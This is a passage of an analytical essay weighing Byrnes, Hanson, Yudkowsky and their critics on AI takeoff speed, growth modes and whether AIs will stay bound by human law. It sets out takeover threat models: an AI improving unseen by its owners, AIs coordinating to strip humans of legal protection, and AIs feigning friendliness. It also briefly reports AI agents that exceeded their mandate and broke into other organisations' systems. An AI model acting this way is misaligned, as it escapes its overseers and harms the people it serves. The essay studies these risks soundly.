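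As with Yudkowsky's case for alien values, none of this depends on the speed of takeoff. Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable and is more hopeful about that than Yudkowsky, though he told Liron Shapira in early 2026 that he would put the chance of doom at 90% if he had to pick a number.

### Why nobody has found it yet

An obvious objection is that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it already, given how much money it would make. Byrnes associates this argument with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has long argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff will be gradual. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare. His examples of good ideas that came late include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that caught on in 2025. These are weak examples, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for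 those ideas. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a $1 million prize, is a better one, since it may have a short, elegant proof that many clever people have failed to find. But his main example is the cortex's algorithm, which certainly exists and which researchers have so far failed to work out.

Others object that language models will reach superintelligence first. Byrnes answers that they won't, "not soon, not ever", though he adds that he could be wrong and that we should find out quite soon.

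Language models might also discover the new approach themselves, which would make it one more step in AI's gradual takeover of AI research. He expects humans to make the discovery, with language models serving as useful research tools, like search engines and programming libraries. He also doesn't think it matters much if he's wrong, because his argument is about what happens after the discovery. This second reply is better, because if 30 person-years really are enough, the takeoff is sudden whoever makes the discovery.

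### Whether weaker versions would come first

The most detailed criticism is a long comment under the post. The commenter expects takeoff to last from about six months to a few years, with some chance of closer to a decade, and doesn't assume that language models will get all the way to superintelligence. The commenter argues that any new approach will exist in a weak form before it exists in a strong one. Developers will combine the weak form with language models and run it on enormous clusters, so it will become part of the existing trend, perhaps accelerating it. In the commenter's view, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a far bigger machine to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

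Byrnes had challenged believers in a gradual takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. The commenter names efficiency. An early version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match a top expert, and closing that gap would take time.

The commenter also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero, estimating that each tenfold increase in its computing power added two to four standard deviations of human skill at Go. On that basis, going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5, takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout the same range,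 the improvement would take about 40,000 times as much computing power.

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes agreed that the new AI would work badly before it worked well. But he thinks the early versions will do nothing that language models can't do already, so they will attract no money and change no trends. Another reader pointed out that evolution works in small steps, so the parts of the brain's algorithm must have been useful one at a time. A third answered that people who copy a steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they add the last piece.

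The disagreement is about whether half of a brain-like algorithm would be useful in a world that has language models. Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has built half of one. Better language models shorten Byrnes's gap, since a new approach has to be further along before anybody notices it. They also make the leap look smaller from outside, because a superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had very capable AI.

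The commenter had relied partly on the years of gradual improvement that went into language models. In a note added to the post in July 2026, Byrnes argues that much of that improvement came from language models' dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI wouldn't share. His argument works only if he is right that brain-like AI would need little of either.

### How new a new paradigm would be

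Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions how different the next kind of AI would be. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) is aimed at people who cite the need for a new paradigm as a reason not to worry. He mentions the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, but doesn't discuss Byrnes.

Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind language models, from 2017. He thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. If so, it would share most of its ancestry with today's models and branch off late.

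He estimates when the next branch will appear using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted t years should last about t more. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next x years is x/(t + x), which reaches 25% when x is a third of t. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally big advance within three years. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so the rule gives the same chance of an advance that big within about five years. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years, so their dates aren't far apart. Both estimates rest on little evidence, and Lindy's law can't be used to predict whether the next big advance will be the one that leads to human-level AI.

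They disagree more about what happens next. Alexander expects companies to leave new ideas untried for as long as bigger language models keep getting better. If that stops, he thinks they will try those ideas, and after a few months of confusion progress will continue from the same place at the same rate. He gives little reason for the rate to stay the same, and another of his points suggests it might not. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up. They now have the computers ready, so a new method could go from an idea to an enormous training run very quickly.

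Byrnes expects his brain-like AI to be a form of machine learning, like today's AI, but we can't infer from that how it would behave. AlphaZero and a language model both use deep learning, and they have little else in common.

### How the premises have held up

Language models have changed a lot since Byrnes made his claims about them in June 2025. When Shapira interviewed him about eight months later, AI agents were writing whole programs from a few lines of instruction. Shapira, a software engineer, said he now rarely looked at his own code. He cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggesting that the best models could handle tasks that take a person many hours, perhaps fourteen.

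Byrnes hadn't yet tried the new coding agents himself, but he believed the reports about them. He withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau", because it implied they would stop improving altogether. He also said that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would probably have underestimated what they can do. His comparison of language models with search engines and programming libraries now fits poorly, because neither of those can finish an afternoon's work alone.

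Byrnes kept the central claim in a narrower form. He now says that language models can do a great deal that resembles their training data, which covers almost all everyday software, but that they can't invent new concepts and keep building on them for months or years. He doesn't think millions of them, sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new human data, would produce anything like science, as humans did. Shapira suggested a workaround in which a second program monitors the AI, takes notes, and starts a new training run every few days. Byrnes warned against reading too much into progress at coding, because AI companies had put so much money into training data for it.

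Later in 2026, Byrnes discussed the evidence in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. One paper he cites found that when a model trained with automatic checks could solve a problem, the same model without that training usually could too, given about a thousand tries. Another claims that long enough training does produce new abilities. Byrnes says readers shouldn't rely too heavily on any of these papers, which mostly test older, openly available models. Language models had also produced new mathematical results by then, but he thinks mathematicians could understand them using concepts they already had. AlphaZero, by contrast, took only days to surpass what humans had learned from centuries of play.

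In the discussion below that post, he repeated that language models can't do a certain kind of "figuring things out", "not now and not ever". He admitted that he finds it hard to turn this into predictions about what they will or won't do in practice, which is a real weakness. The claim has held up through 2026 partly because it now implies less about any task that somebody could set. In the interview he did suggest two experiments. One is to invent a strange programming language, keep it off the internet, and see whether an AI can use it as well as its inventor. The other is to give a fast language model a joystick, an oddly shaped robot body and a month to practise, with no reinforcement learning.

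He told Shapira that he still expects the new paradigm to go from almost unknown to superintelligence in a year or two, or less, with or without self-improvement. He also said that if language models did somehow learn to keep updating their own weights with new knowledge, they would become more ruthless as they did so. In that case the change would probably come from a large AI company that already has data centres and products in use, and much less of his argument for a small team in a basement would apply.

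## Hanson's case for growth shared across the economy

Hanson expects AI to speed up the world economy more than farming or industry did, with many firms taking part. He doubts that any one discovery would be valuable enough to put a single project far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expects a self-improvement loop to do this, and Byrnes expects a new learning algorithm to.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage in which Hanson describes the foom scenario he rejects. In it, a small team's AI becomes better at stealing or innovating than the rest of the world combined, even though the rest of the world has its own AIs and is defending itself. Hanson compares this to a comic-book plot about a supervillain with a secret laboratory, then gives fifteen arguments against it in a single sentence. One reader complained that the sources Hanson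 cites are much weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

### Many small improvements

Several of the fifteen arguments are about a system's architecture, or overall design, as opposed to its content, the particular skills and facts it holds. Hanson says that in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture made only a modest difference to how well systems worked, and that researchers were proposing new architectures less and less often. He compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where a great deal of capable detail matters more than the overall plan.

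In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson adds that most of the value in tools comes from fairly specific ones, and he expects intelligence to consist of many tools that are each only partly general. For example, he thought researchers couldn't yet build a machine to solve all the small, messy problems an insect solves, even with as much computing power as an insect's brain.

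If ability comes from many parts, a huge improvement to one of them helps only a little. Suppose a job needs ten skills for an hour each, and a discovery makes an AI a hundred times faster at one of them. The job now takes nine hours and 36 seconds instead of ten hours. Hanson makes the same point about tractors and home computers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He also says most small improvements come from the people who build and use a thing, not from research laboratories. A secret project has few users, so it should improve more slowly than a product the whole world uses.

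Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if a large share of it comes from a few big advances, and he thinks most progress isn't. He says that in every academic field, the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives have improved in many steps since about 1800, each a small part of the total gain. In 2019 he accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at Go, was a lump, but he thought it was no bigger than you would expect from the previous seventy years of computing.

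Lumpiness affects how much warning people get. If human-level AI depended on a single advance with an average wait of 200 years, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving next year, and Hanson agrees that this would justify working on the risks early. If it instead depends on thousands of small advances, people can tell roughly how far along they are. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he writes that foom was still the main reason he could find for society to worry about AI risk now, and complains that almost nobody had recently examined how likely foom was.

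Language models are mixed evidence on whether content or architecture matters more. They hold a huge amount of content, but one fairly simple algorithm collected all of it, so nobody had to build the tools one by one. Citations are also a rough guide to lumpiness, because they measure researchers' attention to an idea rather than how much it improved a machine.

Steady progress in a system's parts can still produce a sudden change in the whole. The 57th layer of Fermi's reactor was much like the 56 below it, yet it took the reactor past the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Hanson accepts that such thresholds exist, and he thinks our ancestors crossed one.

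### Culture and brain size

The threshold was culture, which Hanson defines as the ability to watch others, work out what is worth copying, and copy it. He thinks human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that the difference at first made us innovate faster, not perform better. Once innovations could spread and accumulate, humans outpaced other animals. In his 2024 debate with Shapira, he said a brain a quarter the size of ours might have supported culture just as well. If he is right, we can infer little from the gap between chimpanzees and humans about what a cleverer machine could do by itself.

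Shapira asked why evolution had then kept enlarging our heads until childbirth became dangerous. Hanson answered that bigger brains helped people analyse complicated social situations and make better use of culture. Shapira argues in his write-up that this answer concedes the point, because if a bigger brain is good for clever analysis of rivals, it should also be good for designing a tool that nobody has seen before. He mentions Albert Einstein, who came up with special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915, though he needed other people's mathematics for the second.

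Shapira also asked whether an ape could become a scientist if it grew up in a perfect simulation of an enlightened ape society. Hanson said that this wouldn't be enough, because apes can't copy well. So he agrees that humans needed a different kind of brain, but the two men disagree about what it was for. Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and primate brains would influence him, as would examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system.

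His emphasis on culture may help the other side in one respect. He told Shapira that growth depends on both invention and the spread of inventions, and that the spread usually matters more. Shapira replied afterwards that one part of a giant AI could pass a discovery to another part in under a millisecond, which would remove the biggest delay in Hanson's account of growth. But fast sharing inside one project spreads only what that project has discovered. AIs in the rest of the world could share discoveries just as quickly if their owners let them.

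### Three growth modes

Hanson bases his forecast of an enormous acceleration on economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) models world output over the last two million years as a series of growth modes, long eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* describes the paper as the main known attempt to explore whether a still faster mode could follow. Nobody measured output for most of those two million years, so Hanson uses figures that the economist Brad De Long derived from population, on the grounds that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaces the oldest figures with newer estimates.

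| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | |
| Farming | 860 years | about 267 times |
| Industry | 15 years | about 57 times |

If the next mode is faster than ours by a similar factor, we can divide today's 15 years by each of these jumps:

15 years ÷ 267 = 0.056 years, or about three weeks

15 years ÷ 57 = 0.26 years, or about three months

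An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. One that doubles every three weeks grows about 170,000-fold.

This calculation leaves out an extra term, doubling every 58 years, that Hanson's equation needs to fit the slow start of industry. If that term counts as a growth mode, the jump from farming to industry splits into two smaller ones, by factors of about 15 and 4. A next jump of either size would give a doubling time of one year or four years, respectively.

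Hanson finds the extra term hard to interpret, so he prefers another equation, which combines an old economy x with a new economy y:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A large a makes the switch from old to new abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit is 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for the start of industry, because industry and farming helped each other. In this version the industrial economy has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but in 2020 the world was only about halfway through the switch to it. Dividing 6.3 years by the size of past jumps in growth rate gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks after the next jump.

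In the 2008 article, Hanson predicts a doubling time of "a week to a month", which is too short for the numbers he gives there. Dividing 15 years by jumps of 60 and 250 again gives about three weeks to three months. Starting from six years would give roughly the range he predicts.

If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, Hanson wrote in 2008, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal. In the two years after that, it might grow a million-fold.

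Hanson thinks only something that replaces human labour could have such an effect. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, while farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small part of the economy. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would be enough, because firms could make new workers far faster than parents can raise them, and the cost of making each one would keep falling. The machines wouldn't have to become any cleverer after that, whereas the acceleration Yudkowsky describes depends on self-improvement and superintelligence.

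### How much the history supports

The forecast relies on only two jumps in the table, or three if we count the much older growth in the size of animal brains, which isn't a measure of output. In a later version of the paper, Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days.

As a check, Hanson fitted his first equation to data up to 1900 and used it to predict growth over the next hundred years. It predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The equation he prefers predicted only 22-fold. Neither result is much evidence about whether another mode is coming, because no new mode began in that century.

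Others read the same history as continuous acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings of world output since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, the next 600, then 200 and 100, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. Since then, doublings have taken 20 years or more. A hyperbola fits that slowdown poorly, because its growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite on a definite date. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004, and its average error is 10%, against 1.8% for his first equation. But that equation has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* warns that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to ordinary argument.

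*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether the trend is relevant. If someone dropped a 100-megaton bomb on New York, we would predict the damage from what we know about bombs, not from the length of past economic transitions. Shapira wants people to reason about AI the same way. A commenter replied that Shapira only appeals to uncertainty and offers no other basis for estimating how fast AI will improve. That reply has some merit, because we can calculate the effects of a bomb, while Yudkowsky has no comparable theory of self-improving AI.

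### Why the world would speed up together

Some industry is nearly always growing much faster than the economy. Hanson points out that such an industry almost always slows down once the size of the whole economy starts to limit it. An AI project that accounts for a millionth of world output would have to double about 20 times to match everybody else combined, and all the while it would need chips, electricity and customers from an economy that doubles every 15 years. Trade is the usual way around this limit, but it also makes the project's partners grow. In the debate, Hanson said the safest prediction is that the entire world will accelerate together.

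He also thinks people could see a new growth mode starting if they looked in the right place. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double, so part of society was already growing at the later industrial rate. The sign Hanson watches for is how many jobs machines take over.

Shapira asked whether this approach would have worked a million years ago. Hanson admitted that an observer who tracked all mammals together might have missed humans, whose numbers doubled only every quarter of a million years. But he pointed out that other species had no way to monitor threats or organise a response. Shapira thinks we may be like a tiger that notices humans only when they start building factories. By then the tiger has a few decades left, but its species needs hundreds of thousands of years to adapt. Humans can react much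 faster than tigers evolve, but on Hanson's 2008 figures they would have only about three years between the first clear sign and an economy that doubles annually.

Earlier jumps in growth also began in small places, such as the Industrial Revolution, which started among a few million people in Britain. Hanson replies that large parts of the world then grew together because others copied the new methods. This is true of the people who could copy them, but apes gained nothing from human growth, and horses lost their place in the economy once engines did their work more cheaply. Shapira argues that a world grows together only as long as its members have something to offer each other, or care about each other. A takeoff that many AI firms share could therefore still leave humans out.

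Hanson accepts that most people might no longer be able to live on their wages. He expects those who own property or shares to become very rich, and thinks a small part of that wealth could keep everyone comfortable. *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* suggests a way for workers to get some of it. A fund would hold assets such as shares and property, and split them into two kinds of claim. One kind would pay out only if, say, the proportion of people in the labour force fell from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. Workers would buy these claims, and investors who expected no such fall would buy the other kind.

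Hanson also relies on shared institutions. He told Shapira that one of the biggest risks is giving AIs separate legal, financial and political systems, because they would then have fewer ties to us when they became powerful. Shapira mentioned his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland, as a reminder that the rule of law sometimes stops protecting the weaker side. Hanson's complaint about "othering" AIs fits with this worry, though in September 2026 he wrote mostly about morality and cultural change.

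### Seven assumptions

Hanson's estimate of the danger comes from multiplying. In 2023 he put the chance of a disastrous foom at much less than 1%, because it would require several things that he thinks are each rare. When he debated Shapira a year later, he listed seven:

1. A weak system improves itself rapidly, by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor it and stop it.
3. It improves across a broad range of abilities.
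4. It has goals and plans, and acts on them.
5. It doesn't obey its creators or any other human.
6. Its values have changed from those of its creators.
7. No other AI notices its grab for power and opposes it.

If each has an even chance and they are all independent, the chance that all seven come true is

0.5⁷ = 0.0078, or about 0.8%

Shapira objected that people can make almost any prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. He could do the same to the opposite prediction by saying that avoiding foom requires excellent security at AI companies, regulators who can halt work at the right moment, and so on. He also argued that the seven steps aren't independent. For example, if a system has already improved by many orders of magnitude and has goals that people don't share, its owners' monitoring has probably failed.

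The difference can be large. Suppose the rapid improvement has an even chance, and each of the other six then has an 80% chance given the ones before it:

0.5 × 0.8⁶ = 0.131, or about 13%

Hanson replied that anyone who thinks the seven go together must name the event that would cause them all. Shapira's candidate is a big jump in a single general ability to find plans that work. Such a jump would explain why the system improves at so many things at once, and why neither its owners nor rival AIs can stop it. It wouldn't explain why the system disobeys people or has different goals from theirs, so Shapira needs a separate argument about values.

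The assumption that a system's values change isn't necessary if its creators got them wrong at the start, as Yudkowsky expects. Removing it doubles the result to about 1.6%, with each remaining assumption still given an even chance.

The answer depends far more on the first assumption. If the chance of such rapid self-improvement is only 2%, the combined probability is about 0.5% even when the other six assumptions are each 80% likely. Shapira is right that multiplying seven separate chances exaggerates the case against foom. But Hanson's low estimate could still hold if he is right that huge, sudden improvements in a single system are rare.

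### Rivals, firms and watchful owners

Hanson thinks we already live among superintelligences, such as large companies. A large company knows much more about marketing and product design than any of its customers, and sometimes uses that knowledge to sell us things we would be better off without. We get by because other companies compete with it. He expects billions of AIs at similar levels to hold each other back in the same way. He accepts that some future AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thinks humans as a whole would do fine if each venture is a small part of the world.

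Shapira answers that companies are only mildly superhuman, because a company that tried to overthrow a government would still have to rely on its employees' human brains. He worries about an AI that can make a billion copies of itself, each far better than the best human at everything.

Hanson also says that an AI of that size would have enormous problems coordinating its own parts, as big companies do. But coordination may be easier for an AI than for a company, because training can adjust every part of a network towards the same goal, which no manager can do with a workforce.

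Competition restrains a powerful AI only if its rivals are nearly as capable. Hanson believes they will be, because he expects progress to come in small steps that spread quickly. His point about competition is therefore not a separate reason to doubt foom, because if he is wrong about how progress will come, he may well be wrong about the rivals too.

He also finds it hard to believe that owners who test and monitor a very profitable AI would miss a radical change in it. One commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* points out that superintelligence can't explain why the owners miss the AI's early growth, because the AI isn't superintelligent yet. Another replied in 2023 that developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically halt a training run. Even if a run did stop, the commenter added, managers might test the model, find nothing alarming and carry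 on.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond what they were supposed to do and broken into other organisations' systems. The companies found out only after the break-ins, and then paused some of their work.

Owners are also more likely to notice a change in an AI's abilities than in its aims, since an AI with different aims may go on doing its job well. They also need time to act. Hanson thinks ordinary testing will be enough because he expects the transition to last about a decade. If a single training run could take a system from well below human ability to far above it in a week, as Byrnes thinks possible, owners might see it happening but not have time to respond.

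## Hanson's case that near-term AIs will resemble humans

In an April 2023 Quillette essay, Hanson argues that developers will design AIs, and competition will select them, to think and act roughly as humans do. "Roughly" allows for large differences, but Hanson points out that humans and their organisations also think only roughly like each other, and we deal with organisations every day. His trust in owners, rivals and courts would make less sense if AIs were nothing like the people those institutions usually deal with.

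Hanson gives no date for when the resemblance will end. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, reports that he thought human-level AI was a century away, perhaps several. In the 2024 debate, he said it was "not at all crazy" to expect that humans will still do some jobs better than AIs in 2100 (Shapira, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*). So his "near term" is better understood as a stage than as a number of years. In this stage, people still build and teach AIs, and AIs take over jobs in a world of human institutions.

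After that, he expects our descendants to be very different from us, whether they are biological or artificial. In "Two Visions Of Heritage", a 2008 post in the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he wrote that beliefs and values should keep changing as innovations accumulate. On his growth forecast, this could happen soon after human-level AI arrives. Ten doublings of the world economy take 150 years at today's pace, but only two and a half years if output doubles every three months. If values change along with the economy, many people who see the first human-level AIs will also see AIs that are very different from us. Hanson accepts something like this, writing in 2023 that living humans might go through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years.

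He has three main reasons for expecting resemblance, and they support different kinds of it.

| Hanson's reason | Inner workings | Behaviour | Values | Social role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs must fit jobs made for people | Little support | Good support in ordinary situations | Weak support | Strong support |
| AIs inherit human culture | Little support | Good support | Some support, if AIs come to care about what they imitate | Some support |
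| AIs face law, competition and reputation | None | Good support while penalties work | None | Strong support |

None of this shows much about inner workings, where only ems would be sure to resemble us.

### Jobs made for people

An AI that replaces a firm's bookkeeper has to read invoices that people wrote, ask a colleague about a missing receipt, and explain an odd figure to a manager. Firms will keep the systems that do this smoothly and drop the others, and developers will copy whatever sells. Hanson says that makers and customers therefore roughly choose the "values" implicit in an AI's actions. They suffer most of the harm if they choose badly, so they have good reason to test for such mistakes. Where a failure could hurt outsiders more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

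This is a strong argument about social role and a fairly good one about behaviour at work. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from role and behaviour to values. A customer who pays for accurate books has no reason to prefer one of two equally accurate systems, even if only that one would stay honest with nobody checking. Hanson puts "values" in quotation marks and seems to mean a pattern in what an AI does. Makers and customers can choose an AI's values in that sense, but only for the situations they have seen or tested.

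Hanson's best reply is that employers can't see inside a new employee either, and they manage with tests and supervision. But employers also know a lot about people in general. A commenter on a recorded conversation with Hanson argues that we have no such knowledge of language models, and calls them alien imitators that are good at seeming human. The commenter says that after a few conversations with a person, you know something of their character and can usually trust it, whereas a language model forms no attachments and can turn into the opposite of what it seemed.

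Hanson could answer that most trust in business doesn't depend on knowing anybody's character. People buy from strangers because they can leave a bad review, demand a refund or go to court. That is reasonable, but it relies on institutions rather than on AIs having values like ours. The commenter would rather build models with more of the brain's architecture. That might not be enough either, since Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be ruthless unless somebody works out which built-in rewards make people kind.

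Jobs also change when different workers fill them. A bookkeeper's job suits a human partly because the client, the manager and the auditor are human. Once AIs do most of those jobs, they can exchange records in a form no person could read, and each AI is under less pressure to behave like a person. This fits Hanson's view that the resemblance is temporary. Unfortunately, it also means the pressure would weaken just as AIs came to run most of the economy.

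### Descendants by culture

Hanson takes the phrase "mind children" from the AI researchers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. His Quillette essay of that name defines genes unusually broadly, as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. DNA used to hold most of these genes, he says, but in humans culture took over that role at least ten thousand years ago. He also counts as genes the tendencies he thinks we are giving AIs to "express and value" things like laughter, music and democracy. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on, so he calls AIs "literally our descendants".

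Unlike the argument from jobs, this one is directly about values. But an AI could express something without valuing it. It could learn to tell good jokes, for example, without caring about laughter. In December 2008 Yudkowsky predicted that any aliens we met would have no sense of humour, because most possible minds have none. Hanson can reply that we make and teach AIs but not aliens. That explains how an AI could come to joke as we do, but it doesn't show that the AI would still value jokes when they stopped being useful. Hanson asserts in the essay that it would, without giving evidence.

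Human tendencies would also have to persist through many generations of AI. If each generation kept 95% of those it received, about 60% would remain after ten generations and 8% after fifty. A reader of Hanson's blog worried that competition would increase the losses, because an AI can gain resources by seeming friendly but may miss chances to take them if it really is friendly. Hanson might well agree that competition will greatly change AI values, since he expects it to do the same to ours.

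Shapira instead objects that culture is useful only to an agent that depends on other agents. He thinks a superintelligence that took over the world very likely wouldn't have a culture. This objection matters less if Hanson is right that many AIs will share the world and have to deal with each other.

Hanson adds that fighting AIs because they are strange would be a "huge evolutionary mistake", since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, the study of how culture evolves, disputes this step. One problem is that selection on DNA produced the instinct to favour descendants. A reader of Hanson's blog asked him to imagine animals that adopt infants at random from their whole species. They would raise more young, but selection wouldn't favour the habit, because most of those young wouldn't carry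 the genes behind it. By Hanson's definition, some of a teacher's pupils are her descendants, but this gives her DNA no advantage.

It is also unclear why anyone should want what natural selection favours. Another reader mentioned therapsids, the extinct animals from which mammals descend. Even a therapsid that could foresee that mice would exist in 200 million years would have had little reason to care.

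Hanson's other argument is an analogy with space. He imagines someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants will eventually dominate and might kill everyone on Earth. He thinks this is a mistake, since no space people exist yet and those who come later will be our descendants. He grants that taking your own side might make sense once both groups exist, and that some hostility might make sense even now for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space. But most people are in that position with AI, because they expect to have human children and grandchildren who will have to live alongside it.

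### Law instead of shared values

Much of Hanson's confidence doesn't depend on AIs sharing our values. He says economists think people rarely break the law or seize each other's property more because of legal punishment and social disapproval than because of ingrained altruism. For example, today's working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their property. They hold back partly because such a grab is hard to organise. They should also fear that if it succeeded, the next grab would be easier and they could be its victims. Hanson expects AIs to face similar risks.

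Hanson had defended this way of thinking in "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?", a 2008 post in the same volume. Economists usually assume that people are selfish, live forever, know everything and make no mental mistakes. Hanson wrote that, as a first approximation, economists "can't usually tell" whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. Yudkowsky had claimed that if people were truly selfish, the economy would either collapse or need vastly more policing. Hanson thought a global economy of selfish creatures would need only somewhat more policing.

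In Hanson's view, humans and AIs both respond to rewards and penalties, and can have similar social roles as owners, workers and parties to a contract. He wants AIs to have a stake in these arrangements, and thinks it unwise to enslave any AI that might plausibly resent it. He expects freeing AIs to cost their owners little, because AIs will be so easy to copy that competition will keep their wages near subsistence.

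Carlsmith's second criticism is that Hanson takes it too much for granted that legal and social incentives will still protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a group of AIs would gain G by seizing human property and lose L if others stopped and punished it, and let p be the chance of that happening. The attempt doesn't pay if

pL > (1 − p)G

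If L is nine times G, any chance of punishment above 10% is enough to deter the group. But if humans are too weak to punish anyone, p depends on whether other AIs would do it for them.

Hanson thinks AIs would have a reason to keep the old legal system. According to Yudkowsky's summary of his view, they couldn't coordinate to break it because each would fear losing its own legal protection. Hanson added in "Two Visions Of Heritage" that future creatures would probably enforce limited property rights, for example to land or sunlight, just to keep the peace. He argued that even a tiny share of their vast wealth would be plenty for unproductive "ancients" to live on.

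Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of the legal system. An AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code, so it would have far fewer problems with cheating than a selfish human would. Hanson had suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove they were honest or committed to a plan, and the same openness could help them trust each other in a plot against us. In the exchange printed in the book, Hanson did not answer this objection, though he did answer Yudkowsky's other one, about how far AIs could improve themselves.

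A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives a better reply. Smart people could in principle unite and defeat everyone else, the commenter says, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. AIs may not either. This is a good answer to anyone who simply assumes a war between humans and AIs. It's less reassuring about a smaller alliance of AIs and some humans, and Hanson agrees that any coalition with a temporary majority of force might try to seize power.

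The fear of setting a precedent may also be weaker than he thinks. AIs could agree to take property only from humans, and they would be as safe as before as long as the agreement held. Governments have often robbed one group while protecting everybody else. In a discussion on Hanson's blog, someone (apparently Hanson) pointed out that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers. A reader replied that foragers survived mainly in places that farmers couldn't easily reach or didn't want.

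Hanson's own account of property raises a further problem. He wrote in 2008 that future creatures wouldn't enforce a system that gave most income to a few ancients. When Yudkowsky asked him to explain, step by step, how a poor majority of AIs would get rid of such a system, Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. The answer matters because whatever lets AIs cancel large human claims might also let them cancel small ones. This could happen even if small claims aren't worth fighting over, since taking property from a very weak owner might not involve much of a fight.

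Gradual progress wouldn't remove this worry. A commenter on Hanson's *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?* pointed out that Paul Christiano and others who don't expect sudden leaps still fear AI coups, and asked Hanson which of their premises he rejects. His closest answer is that a coup inside one AI venture needn't threaten the rest of the world. That may not hold if thousands of organisations run copies of the same few AI models, because the same hidden fault could show up in all of them, whereas human coups happen one at a time, among people with different loyalties.

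### Treating AIs as an alien group

Hanson thinks many people fear AI for the wrong reason. He says people "other" a group when they expect a conflict and want to present a united front, although in recent centuries they have usually done better by trading with their enemies. He suspects that the idea of powerful, unfamiliar AIs triggers a general fear of difference, and says "hate" and "intolerance" aren't too strong as words for this reaction.

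Hanson treats this as his best single explanation of why people disagree about AI risk. Karger and Tetlock had subject experts and skilled forecasters discuss the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change. Hanson noted that AI was the only danger on which long discussion failed to close the gap between the two groups. One of his readers offered a simpler explanation, that there are historical or scientific results on the other dangers that can bring people's estimates together, but few on AI.

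The charge of prejudice also fits some of its targets badly. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky and people close to him are generally happy to care about AI welfare and don't mind that AI minds run on silicon. He adds that fear of someone different is sometimes justified. If Bob is unusual because he likes to murder people, his neighbours aren't bigots for wanting to keep him away from power. Hanson therefore has to show that AIs won't be dangerous before he can attribute fear of them to prejudice, and his case that they won't be depends on his arguments about jobs, culture and law.

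He also makes a moral argument by comparing AIs to future humans. Our values have changed enormously over the centuries, and he thinks this happened mostly through competition and economic and social change, not because people reasoned their way to better ones. He expects future humans' values to drift away from ours in the same way. If we can accept that, he sees no good reason to be stricter with AIs, and he notes that we're glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us.

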